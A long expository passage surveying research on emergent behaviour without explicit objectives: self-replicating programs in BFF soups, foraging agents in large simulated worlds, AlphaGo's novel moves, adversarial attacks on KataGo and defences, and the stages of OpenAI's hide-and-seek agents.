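Their main language, BFF, extends Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language with eight commands. A BFF program is a string of bytes on a tape. It can read and rewrite its own tape with two "heads", pointers that move along it. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are commands, which move a head, add or subtract 1, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, or begin and end a loop. The value zero is used to exit loops, and everything else does nothing. The experiment works as follows:

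1. Fill a soup with 2¹⁷ (131,072) programs of 64 random bytes each.
2. In each round, or epoch, pair programs at random and join each pair into one 128-byte tape.
3. Run each tape from the beginning until the program stops or has read 2¹³ (8,192) characters.
4. Cut the tape in the middle and return both halves, with any changes, to the soup.
5. Change a few random bytes as background mutation, at a standard rate of 0.024 percent.

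The number of programs is fixed, and nothing scores them. A program can become more common only by overwriting another program with a copy of itself. If the left program in a pair copies itself over the right one, regardless of what the right one contained, one copy becomes two.

The core of one replicator from these soups is the loop `[{.>]`. It moves the writing head one place left, copies the byte at the reading head to that position, moves the reading head one place right and repeats. Both heads start at the first byte, so the writing head wraps round to the far end of the joined tape and fills the second half backwards. The backward copy is identical to the original because the whole program is a palindrome.

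To detect a takeover, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues devised a measure they call high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = Shannon entropy per byte − compressed size per byte

Shannon entropy measures how varied the individual bytes are. It is 8 bits per byte if all 256 values are equally common, and zero if every byte is the same. The compressed size, also in bits per byte, stands in for the length of the shortest possible description, which can't be computed in general. Random bytes score about zero, because their entropy and compressed size are both about 8 bits per byte. A soup of zeros also scores zero. If the soup is filled with copies of one program that uses 16 different byte values four times each, the entropy is 4 bits per byte. A compressor needs to store little more than one copy of the program, so the score is close to 4. A high score means that the bytes are varied but arranged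 in repeated patterns.

The score jumped in about 40 percent of 1,000 standard runs within 16,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call this a transition from "pre-life" to "life". A compression ratio alone is limited evidence for that claim, but inspection of individual soups confirmed that self-replicating programs had taken them over. They also ran several comparisons, with 1,000 runs of each kind.

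| Starting soup and conditions | Epochs | Runs with a transition |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs, background mutation | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random programs, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random programs, background mutation | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random programs plus one hand-written replicator | 128 | 22% |

The short runs test whether a replicator was there from the start. If one was, it would have had enough time to take over within 128 epochs, but only three runs (0.3 percent) had a transition. The hand-written replicator shows that these runs would miss many cases, since even a working replicator often dies early. Half the time it is on the right of its pair, where the program on the left may overwrite it. Still, 0.3 percent is far below 40 percent. The runs without mutation show that random byte changes were not necessary either. Agüera y Arcas and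 colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

They also traced one transition by giving every byte a tag that was copied along with it. The soup began with more than 8 million different tags. In a run without a transition, the number fell slowly to about 3 million. In the traced run, it suddenly collapsed as copies of a few tags filled the soup. They followed these tags back to a tape at about epoch 2,355, which held the first replicator. That replicator could not handle zeros, which spread through the soup, and a new family of replicators then took over.

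Replicators also arose in other languages. In one version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself to the neighbouring program, and almost all runs had a transition within 1,000 epochs. On a grid of 16-byte programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor, the first replicators copied themselves in a roundabout way, using temporary storage. Later replicators usually replaced them by using the chip's block-copy instructions.

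SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, never produced a replicator from a random start, even after billions of executions. When the researchers put a replicator in the soup themselves, it often took over. But the shortest one they could write was 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language, while the first replicators in the other languages were much shorter. The researchers suspect that this length strongly affects whether replicators arise, though it is probably not the only factor.

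SUBLEQ can carry out any computation, so rules that allow a rich range of behaviour do not guarantee that replicators will appear. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) proves a stronger result by constructing a cellular automaton, a grid world like the Game of Life, that can run any computer program but cannot support non-trivial self-replication. Small computing heads move along a row of cells and leave marks behind. A head stops for good when it comes near another head or reaches a cell that another head has marked. Each head can therefore compute within its own territory but cannot pass on what is needed to make a copy.

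### Random search as a simpler explanation

In July 2026, two of the scientists behind *Computational Life* and three colleagues questioned part of its explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) point out in *BFF* that a compression score reveals a replicator only after it has spread through the soup, so the score cannot distinguish a replicator's first appearance from its takeover. They therefore built a test for single programs.

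The test runs a program next to random bytes, takes whatever the program has written into the second half, runs that next to fresh random bytes, and continues for five generations. It does this in nine separate chains and counts how many of the 64 bytes keep reappearing in the right places. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 do. The threshold is below 64 because some replicators leave unused bytes alone.

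Knierim and colleagues then compared the soup with two kinds of search in which programs never interact. One makes every program from scratch, and the other starts with random programs and keeps changing a small share of their bytes. The table gives the average number of programs each search tested before finding a replicator. The soup needed about 5 million.

| How the search chooses new bytes | Whole program made from scratch | One byte in 100 changed per round |
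|---|---|---|
| All 256 values equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| In the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Half commands, half other values | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the commands | 94,000 | 990,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the two heads 64 bytes apart, so that each starts at the beginning of its own half. With that choice, making programs from scratch took about 50 times fewer tests than the soup. (The paper gives a factor of 25, which fits if one counts the soup's 2.5 million interactions and not the two programs tested after each.)

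Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to find replicators in BFF. The numbers support this, but random search beats the soup of interacting programs only when its bytes are well chosen. If all byte values are equally likely, the soup is about 6 times faster than making programs from scratch and nearly 90 times faster than gradual mutation. Before a replicator took over, each interaction in the soup changed between one byte in 100 and one in 50. Gradual mutation at those rates, with the soup's own mix of bytes, needed 10 to 19 million tests and was still two to four times slower than the soup.

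The soup therefore does better than blind mutation, probably in part because copying fills it with useful commands. The soup finds this better mix of bytes by itself, but anyone who knows the language could supply a still better one with a line of code that makes half the bytes commands, without knowing what a replicator looks like.

Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators form in stages, as programs copy short pieces into longer ones and then combine those. They call it a merger when a program copies a run of bytes that had not previously been copied together. In some runs they cancelled any interaction that built on too many earlier mergers or combined pieces from too many sources. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat later under the strictest ordinary limits. When they forbade copying altogether, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting 1,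 replicators still appeared in 40 percent of very long runs. Blocking mergers did, however, stop replicators from taking over the soup.

The 2024 measurements still hold after this reply. Soups with no objective and no mutation do come to consist mostly of replicators, and interaction is the only possible cause in those soups. But the reply refutes the suggestion that interaction, or assembly in stages, is especially good at producing the first replicator, because short replicators are common enough in BFF for a reasonably well-aimed random search to find them. Interaction is still necessary for replicators to take over, since a program that never interacts with another cannot spread. Knierim and colleagues still think that biological evolution gains a lot from recombining genes, but they no longer consider BFF a good model of how it does so.

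### Foraging and predation in large worlds

The important activity in the soups takes place within a few dozen bytes. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without an objective when the inhabitants have bodies, senses and space to move around in.

Their world is a grid of land and water that ranges from 64 × 64 cells in the smallest version to 1,024 × 1,024 in the largest. Agents need water, energy and biomass, the material their bodies are made of. Every action uses a little energy and water. Water flows downhill, and energy slowly grows on biomass that no agent has eaten. The total biomass never changes, and when an agent dies, everything it carried stays in its cell.

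All agents sense their own age, health and supplies, and the resources in their cell. Depending on the experiment, they may also have a compass and a view of the surrounding 7 × 7 patch. They can rest, turn, step forward, eat one of the three resources or reproduce, and in some experiments they can attack, which kills every agent in the 3 × 3 square in front of them. A small neural network with 10,000 to 25,000 parameters and no memory of earlier steps chooses each action.

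The first agents have random networks. An agent that has collected enough resources can produce a child, which appears behind it with some of its supplies and a copy of its network. The simulator adds a small, normally distributed random number (standard deviation 0.03) to each copied value. There is no reward and no training within a lifetime. Runs lasted up to two million steps, and populations in the largest worlds exceeded 60,000.

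On a map called Beach, agents without a compass often made their own environment uninhabitable. In one 256 × 256 run, the agents in the water multiplied quickly. Some wandered onto land, couldn't find the way back and died there, leaving their biomass behind. As more agents died on land, food disappeared from the water and piled up on the beach. The last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

With a compass, some agents began to travel inland, eat the biomass and return to the water, which the researchers call "mining". A network without memory could do this by heading one way when its supplies are full and the other way when they run low. In one run, the miners cleared the whole beach within about 50,000 steps, and the population survived to the end. Bejjani and colleagues counted such events by looking for a fall of at least 10 percent in the free biomass on land. The table gives the results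 of four runs under each condition on Beach.

| World size | Starting population | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Bejjani and colleagues say that some behaviours appear only in sufficiently large worlds. On Beach, the evidence for this is a single run in which agents without a compass mined the largest world, and biomass fell by 12.4 percent, barely enough to count as mining. Agents with a compass mined worlds of every size. They did so less reliably in small worlds but removed a larger share of the biomass, which fell by an average of about 80 percent in the smallest world and 14 percent in the largest.

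The claim that scale makes mining more reliable has better support. The researchers ran another 192 simulations in worlds of two sizes, 128 × 128 and 512 × 512. At any given time, a larger world without mining was about six times as likely to develop it, and extinction was about 25 times less likely. The compass had an even larger effect, raising the rate at which mining began about 35-fold. The researchers suggest that world size helps because larger populations produce more mutants, and so try more behaviours, and are less likely to die out by chance before a mutant succeeds.

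The shape of the land also affected whether agents mined. Agents with a compass mined in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads back to water. They mined in three of four runs beside a channel and two of four around a lake, where no such simple rule works.

Vision had its clearest effects on a map that was all ocean. In 512 × 512 worlds, agents that could see moved less, ate more often and kept an average population of about 16,300, against 7,300 for blind agents. Sighted agents also attacked only a third as often, but made about 75 kills per 100 attacks, against 38. Bejjani and colleagues take this as a sign of specialised predation, since killing another agent releases its resources. But the kill rate alone is weak evidence, because blind agents in small worlds sometimes had even higher rates, up to about 107 kills per 100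 attacks. One attack can kill several agents at once, and blind agents tended to crowd together. The largest worlds provide better evidence, because sighted agents there attacked rarely but accurately, while blind agents made only 24 kills per 100 attacks.

It is hard to judge how surprising these results were, because the builders did not say beforehand what they expected. They supplied a compass, an attack action and corpses that contained food, so navigation and predation could not have surprised them much. The only result they call unexpected is that vision made populations much steadier over time.

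### Specification failure without an objective

A reward loophole requires a stated objective, and Tierra and BFF have none. Nobody wrote down "make copies" as a stand-in for another goal, although copying can look like a hidden objective and Ray himself says that his creatures "invent their own fitness functions". A parasite that multiplies therefore hasn't satisfied the wording of a goal while missing its point. Parasites also increased diversity, which is what Ray wanted.

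The same is true of extinction. No formula favoured the behaviour of the agents that died on the beach over survival. Each generation came from the agents that had managed to reproduce, regardless of what the population would need 100,000 steps later.

Simulator loopholes can still occur in worlds without a set goal, because researchers hope for certain outcomes and the rules as coded can prevent them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried BFF on one long tape instead of many short ones. When both heads started at the point where execution began, trivial replicators without a loop quickly took over the tape. After the team moved one head's starting position, more capable replicators could arise. They mention a similar problem in an older soup of mathematical functions built by Walter Fontana. Two copies of the identity function, which returns whatever it receives, produced a third, and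 the function often took over. Researchers banned it in some experiments. In both cases, researchers changed the rules because the winning form of copying was too dull, although it broke no rule and no score had encouraged it.

As with the circling boat, whether a strategy counts as a success or a fault depends on what the researchers wanted. The Tierran program that unrolled its copying loop had also evolved a way to get double its share of processor time. Ray lists this among the program's adaptations, but someone testing whether the scheduler was fair would have reported it as a bug.

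Researchers measure properties of these worlds, such as compressibility or biomass on land, but no program gains from a high reading, so selection does not favor programs that exploit flaws in the measure. A measure can still be wrong, and Knierim and colleagues describe a program that their detector would accept although it cannot keep copying itself. It consists mostly of two alternating byte values around a four-byte copier, and each run shifts the whole pattern by two places. Because the pattern repeats every two bytes, 56 of the 64 bytes still match, above the threshold of 48, but after enough generations the copier reaches the edge and breaks. A random search might find such a program by chance, but a search that bred programs for high detector scores would favor it, because the detector would then be an objective.

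Some builders of these worlds have deliberately added a goal, or planned to. Barricelli had his number organisms compete for a cell by playing a simple game called TacTix, and let the winner reproduce. Ray planned to insert pieces of ordinary software into Tierran programs and reward the programs with processor time for running it well, which would have required him to define good performance.

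## Go: new strategies under exact rules and an exact objective

A computer can apply the rules of the board game Go exactly. The builders of a Go program want it to win, and training rewards it for winning, so they don't need a proxy for success. If the program does something strange, faulty physics or a badly chosen score is unlikely to be the reason.

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it. Most rule sets have a "superko" rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

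### How AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero learned to play

Go has far too many positions for a program to search them all, and it is hard to tell from a position who is ahead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo, built by the research company DeepMind, dealt with these problems using two kinds of neural network. A policy network suggested moves, and a value network judged positions. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through play. The value network learned to predict the winner by training on games that the policy network played against itself. In March 2016, a version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in a five-game match in Seoul.

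Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes in the board and its recent history and produces two outputs. One is a probability p for every possible move. The other is a forecast v of the result, where +1 is a win for the player to move and −1 is a loss. The network starts with random settings and improves by self-play, in which both players are copies of the same program:

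1. In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play into the future. At every step, the simulation picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average forecast for the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network thinks likely but the search has rarely tried, and it is proportional to p / (1 + N), where N is the number of earlier visits.
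2. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path.
3. The program chooses its actual move according to how often the search visited each option. These visit counts give a second set of probabilities, π.
4. After the game, the program records the winner, z, as +1 or −1 for each position.
5. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z, and the new network plays the next games.

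Step 5 minimises this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The second, summed over all moves, penalises the network for giving low probability to moves that the search favoured. The third keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large.

The training loop works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to predict the moves the search would find, so the next search starts from better guesses and looks further ahead. Because the program plays against itself, its opponent improves at the same rate. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that this lets the program learn from "the strongest player in the world: AlphaGo itself". Researchers call the resulting sequence of ever harder tasks an autocurriculum. Autocurricula can also arise between agents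 in a simulated physical world, as in hide-and-seek.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict expert human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a different kind of strategy from the experts'.

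### Move 37 against Lee Sedol

The most famous example of unfamiliar strategy came earlier, on move 37 of the second game in Seoul. AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down toward the edge. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver, who led the project, explains that Go players learn to play this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some players thought the person placing its stones had made a mistake.

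The convention exists because a player who receives a shoulder hit can usually extend along the line below and take the territory between that line and the edge. If the hit is on the fifth line, the opponent gets territory along the fourth, which players traditionally considered too much to give up. In return, the attacker gets stones facing the centre, whose value is much harder to calculate. AlphaGo's evaluation favoured the exchange. Silver says the stone became part of a pattern in the middle of the board that ended up winning the game. His explanation is short and he has an interest in the result, and a single win cannot show how much one move contributed, but the move clearly wasn't the blunder it appeared to be.

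According to the figure usually quoted from DeepMind, AlphaGo's model of human play gave the move a probability of about one in 10,000. This is unusually good evidence of surprise because the model was trained on human games before the move was played. The figure estimates how unlikely a human was to play there, but it doesn't show what AlphaGo's builders expected. Evidence of their surprise comes from Marc Lanctot, a DeepMind researcher who watched from London. He told Dharna and colleagues that the coworker explaining the game to the room stopped, taken aback, and that the people watching spent the next hour or two unsure what AlphaGo was planning.

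The formula for U shows how a program that began by imitating people could still find such a move. Suppose two moves look equally good so far, and the network gives the first a probability of 50 percent and the second a probability of 1 in 10,000. The search will visit the first move about 5,000 times before the second has the larger bonus and gets its first visit. After that, the second move's average forecast also affects how often the search visits it. The human games therefore influenced where AlphaGo looked first, but a long enough search could still lead it to choose a different move.

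### Corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero found and then dropped

Over centuries, Go players have worked out standard corner sequences, called joseki, that give both sides a fair result. AlphaGo Zero started training without any examples of them. Silver and colleagues searched its training games and noted when five common human joseki first appeared.

The corner sequence the program played most often changed during training. After 10 hours, it favoured a weak move. After 47 hours, it favoured a standard corner invasion that professionals also play, and it later switched to a previously unknown variation of it. Its style changed too. At three hours it captured stones greedily, like a beginner, and by 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several fights going on at once.

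Silver says in the interview that the program discovered all the joseki that humans played, which goes further than the five in the paper. He adds that professionals now study AlphaGo Zero's own joseki and use them in top-level play.

The order in which AlphaGo Zero learned things also surprised its builders. In a "ladder", one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it, so the stones zigzag across the board. Beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons, because the same two moves repeat until the group reaches the edge or a friendly stone. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

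### How professional play changed after 2016

If these programs had found good moves that people had overlooked, human players should have been able to learn from them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for evidence in more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They examined only the first 60 moves of each game and measured two things:

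- **Decision quality** is 100 minus the win rate, in percentage points, that a player gave up by not choosing the best move. KataGo, a strong open-source program, supplied the best move and both win rates. A move that lowers the chance of winning from 52 to 49 percent scores 97.
- **Novelty** is 60 minus the number of the first move that makes the game differ from every earlier game in the database. A game that leaves known paths at move 10 scores 50.

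Decision quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2016 and 2017. Novelty also jumped, although it had been slowly declining, as it must when the database of earlier games keeps growing.

The researchers then compared novel moves with familiar ones, adjusting for player and stage of the game. Before the superhuman programs, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower on average than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves scored about 0.60 points higher than before and novel moves about 1.11 points higher, so the gap shrank to roughly 0.09. This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, since novel moves were still no better than familiar ones, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

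Memorising the programs' moves may have helped players, but it cannot explain all of the change in their play. Quality also rose among the 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. It rose for moves 21 to 50 too, although 99 percent of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Adding 600,000 computer-generated moves to the database, with dates just before the programs arrived, hardly changed the novelty trend.

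*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, a more recent study, dates the start of the change earlier. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured "tension" (how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another) in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used KataGo to estimate how an extra stone at a random point would shift control of each group and contested area, then linked those that shifted together. Tension was fairly stable until it began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high since. Ordinary improvement is an unlikely cause, because stronger players produce less tension than weaker ones.

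AlphaGo cannot have started the rise after 2008, which coincided with earlier programs such as Crazy Stone that were well below superhuman strength. Cerioli and colleagues also cite research that found that players who learn from programs converge on fewer patterns. A burst of new moves could still come before this narrowing if players explore at first and then settle on the same discoveries.

### An attacker that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

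Both studies used KataGo to evaluate professional play. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did, and with enough search it is far stronger than any human. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs that beat KataGo almost every time, even though human amateurs could beat those programs.

The attackers had no special moves. During training, they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. Unlike in ordinary self-play, each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the game, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. It also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when searching ahead. An untrained attacker would lose every game against the full-strength program, so training started with older, weaker versions and moved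 on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. KataGo had surrounded most of the board, but a few of the attacker's stones remained inside its territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. The computer rules leave them on the board and give no points for an area that contains enemy stones. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and won with the points from its one small corner. This comes close to a simulator loophole, but KataGo had trained under these exact rules, so its pass was a mistake. The attack worked in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

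A second attacker, trained against the protected version of KataGo, found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. An amateur could count the ring's liberties and save it in time.

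Training this attacker took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker won 97.3 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

People can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 percent of his games without computer help against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others have used the attack against several other leading programs.

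### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08 percent of games started from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after further training against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47 percent of games by using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the new KataGo, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type. The table gives the results of new attacks on each defended program.

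| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
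| New type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. The superko rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo's input marks the moves that superko forbids.

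The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had already faced, and the newly trained attacker in the table won just 4 percent when the program searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. The latest KataGo network they tested was from May 2024, so their results don't show how well later versions would hold up.

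### What self-play leaves out

KataGo's lead developer suggested that the weakness might come from its convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. The network might have learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues built a program around a vision transformer, which does not rely on local patches in the same way, and trained it by self-play to roughly the level of top professionals. The new program had the same weakness. It even lost 2.5 percent of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it.

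They consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, though they have not ruled out a more general problem with deep learning. Idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real program plays only a tiny fraction of possible games, all against a copy of itself. If the program wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, neither copy is likely to attack one, so the training games contain little to correct the mistake.

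Self-play can thus find strategies that people have missed, yet fail to find some that people consider easy. AlphaGo Zero kept or dropped corner sequences according to whether they won, so it could abandon moves that people had taught for generations. But those sequences had to win only against AlphaGo Zero itself. The objective "win the game" is exact only once the opponent is specified, and in self-play the opponent is always a copy of the learner.

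The defended programs saw many games in which rings died, but still misjudged rings of a slightly different size or with different stones inside, so a lack of suitable opponents does not fully explain their mistakes. People barely notice these differences, because they have learned to recognise a ring and count its liberties. The programs had learned to handle the examples without learning that general idea. Tseng and colleagues therefore call for more varied opponents, for example by training against a whole population of strategies, and for training that generalises better from each attack.

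## Hide-and-seek: six strategies from one simple reward

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) used self-play to train two teams of agents at hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world, where agents could push, carry and climb things. The reward depended on little except whether a seeker could see a hider. Over hundreds of millions of games, the teams worked through six strategies, and the last two surprised the researchers.

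### The rules and the reward

The game runs in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, on a square play area 18 metres wide. Each game, or episode, has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated. There are also fixed walls and rooms, whose layout changes from game to game. Agents have three kinds of action, which they can combine in a single step:

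- **Move:** push themselves along the floor in any direction, and turn.
- **Grab:** attach themselves to the nearest object for as long as they keep the action switched on.
- **Lock:** fix an object in place. Only the team that locked it can unlock it.

Grabbing and locking work only on objects a short distance in front of the agent.

An episode lasts 240 steps. The first 96 (40 percent) are a preparation phase, in which the seekers cannot move and no agent gets a reward. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area gets −10. Agents get no reward for touching a box or climbing a ramp.

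Each agent sees only the objects and other agents that are in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. It receives their positions and velocities rather than images. It also has 30 range sensors pointing in all directions, and a memory. Hiders and seekers share one neural network, but each agent acts only on its own observations.

### How a reward for hiding can teach building

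Hiders earn nothing in the preparation phase, which is when they have to build a shelter. Training therefore needs a way to credit an early push on a box with points that arrive much later. It uses a second network, the critic, to forecast how much reward is still to come. At each step, the learning algorithm calculates:

δ = r + 0.998 × V(after) − V(before)

Here r is the reward at that step and V is the critic's forecast. Suppose a hider slides a box into the last open doorway of a room, and the forecast rises from 20 to 60 (invented numbers). The reward is still zero, but δ is about 40. The algorithm adds up δ over the steps that follow an action, giving each step about 5 percent less weight than the one before, and makes actions with a positive total more likely. The factor 0.998 discounts later rewards slightly, so a point 96 steps away counts for about 0.83.

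The critic can't learn that closed rooms are valuable until some hiders have ended up in one, which at first happens by accident. This is one reason the agents needed so many games.

### Six stages of strategy and counter-strategy

The table shows how many episodes had been played when each strategy appeared. The figure for the last stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others from Baker and colleagues.

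| Stage | Team that changed | Strategy | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Running away and chasing | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders | Building shelters | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers | Climbing in with ramps | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders | Moving and locking the ramps | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers | Surfing on boxes | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders | Locking all the boxes | About 458 million |

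At first, the agents moved randomly. Seekers gradually learned to chase, so a hider in the open lost points for most of the game. Hiders learned to push boxes together, or against existing walls, and lock them. Since seekers cannot unlock the hiders' boxes, a closed shelter can keep the hiders out of sight for all 144 scoring steps.

The seekers then learned to get over the wall by dragging a ramp to the shelter, running up it and jumping in. This took another 75 million episodes, probably because a seeker earns no reward until it has completed all the steps in order. The hiders, who already knew how to drag and lock objects, learned to counter this in only 10 million more. During the preparation phase, they dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area, locked them there and built their shelter well away from them.

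In the fifth stage, the seekers brought a box to one of the locked ramps. A seeker would climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. Baker and colleagues call this "box surfing". The hiders responded by locking every unused box before building their shelter.

As well as watching games to identify the stages, Baker and colleagues recorded how far boxes and ramps moved and how many ended up locked, with separate figures for the preparation phase. Hiders moved and locked more boxes during preparation when they began to build shelters, and ramps moved more in the main phase when seekers began to use them. Box surfing slightly increased box movement in the main phase, and the defence against it increased the number of boxes locked during preparation. These measurements are useful because an observer who expects to see a fort might be too quick to find one. But they don't identify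 a strategy by themselves, because the distance a box travels doesn't show where it went or why.

The hiders also learned to share the work. They often fetched one box each, and during preparation teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three 36 percent more. Even so, the hiders' average reward kept falling after they discovered the defence against surfing. Baker and colleagues think teams of one or two often ran out of time before locking everything.

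### Why each strategy made the next one worthwhile

The two teams created an autocurriculum for each other, as AlphaGo Zero did for itself. Researchers at DeepMind had introduced the term six months earlier in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). The paper begins with a one-player version of Go, in which the player has to surround as much of the board as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the exercise into ordinary Go, which gives the first player much more to learn.

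Leibo and colleagues treat each new challenge in an autocurriculum as a change in the relative value of different behaviors. In hide-and-seek, for example, a hider who locks the ramps while the seekers ignore them wastes time it could have spent on the shelter. Once the seekers use ramps, locking them can decide the game. The physics and the reward formula have not changed, but the hiders face a different task because the seekers' behavior has changed.

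Leibo and colleagues also explain why such a sequence may not keep producing new strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, each choice beats one option and loses to another, so learners can cycle through the same three choices forever. Learners may also forget how to beat an old strategy, which then becomes useful again. In a game with few possible strategies, competition should settle into an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

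Over the six stages, the hide-and-seek teams' strategies accumulated rather than repeating in a cycle. Hiders in the last stage still build shelters and lock the ramps, and they also lock the spare boxes. They have to keep up their old defences because the old attacks would still work without them. A seeker that can surf, for example, can also use any ramp the hiders leave unlocked.

### Box surfing at the level of the rules

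Baker and colleagues write that they had originally expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine, "We were definitely surprised by things like that, like box surfing", and the magazine reported that the first four stages had not surprised the team. By the standards of the field, this is good evidence that box surfing was unexpected. It is still a recollection, but the researchers published it with the results and named the stage they had expected to be last. Surfing appeared 270 million episodes after ramp defence, more than twice as long as it had taken to reach ramp defence, so the team would have reported only four stages if they had stopped training when they thought there were no more to find.

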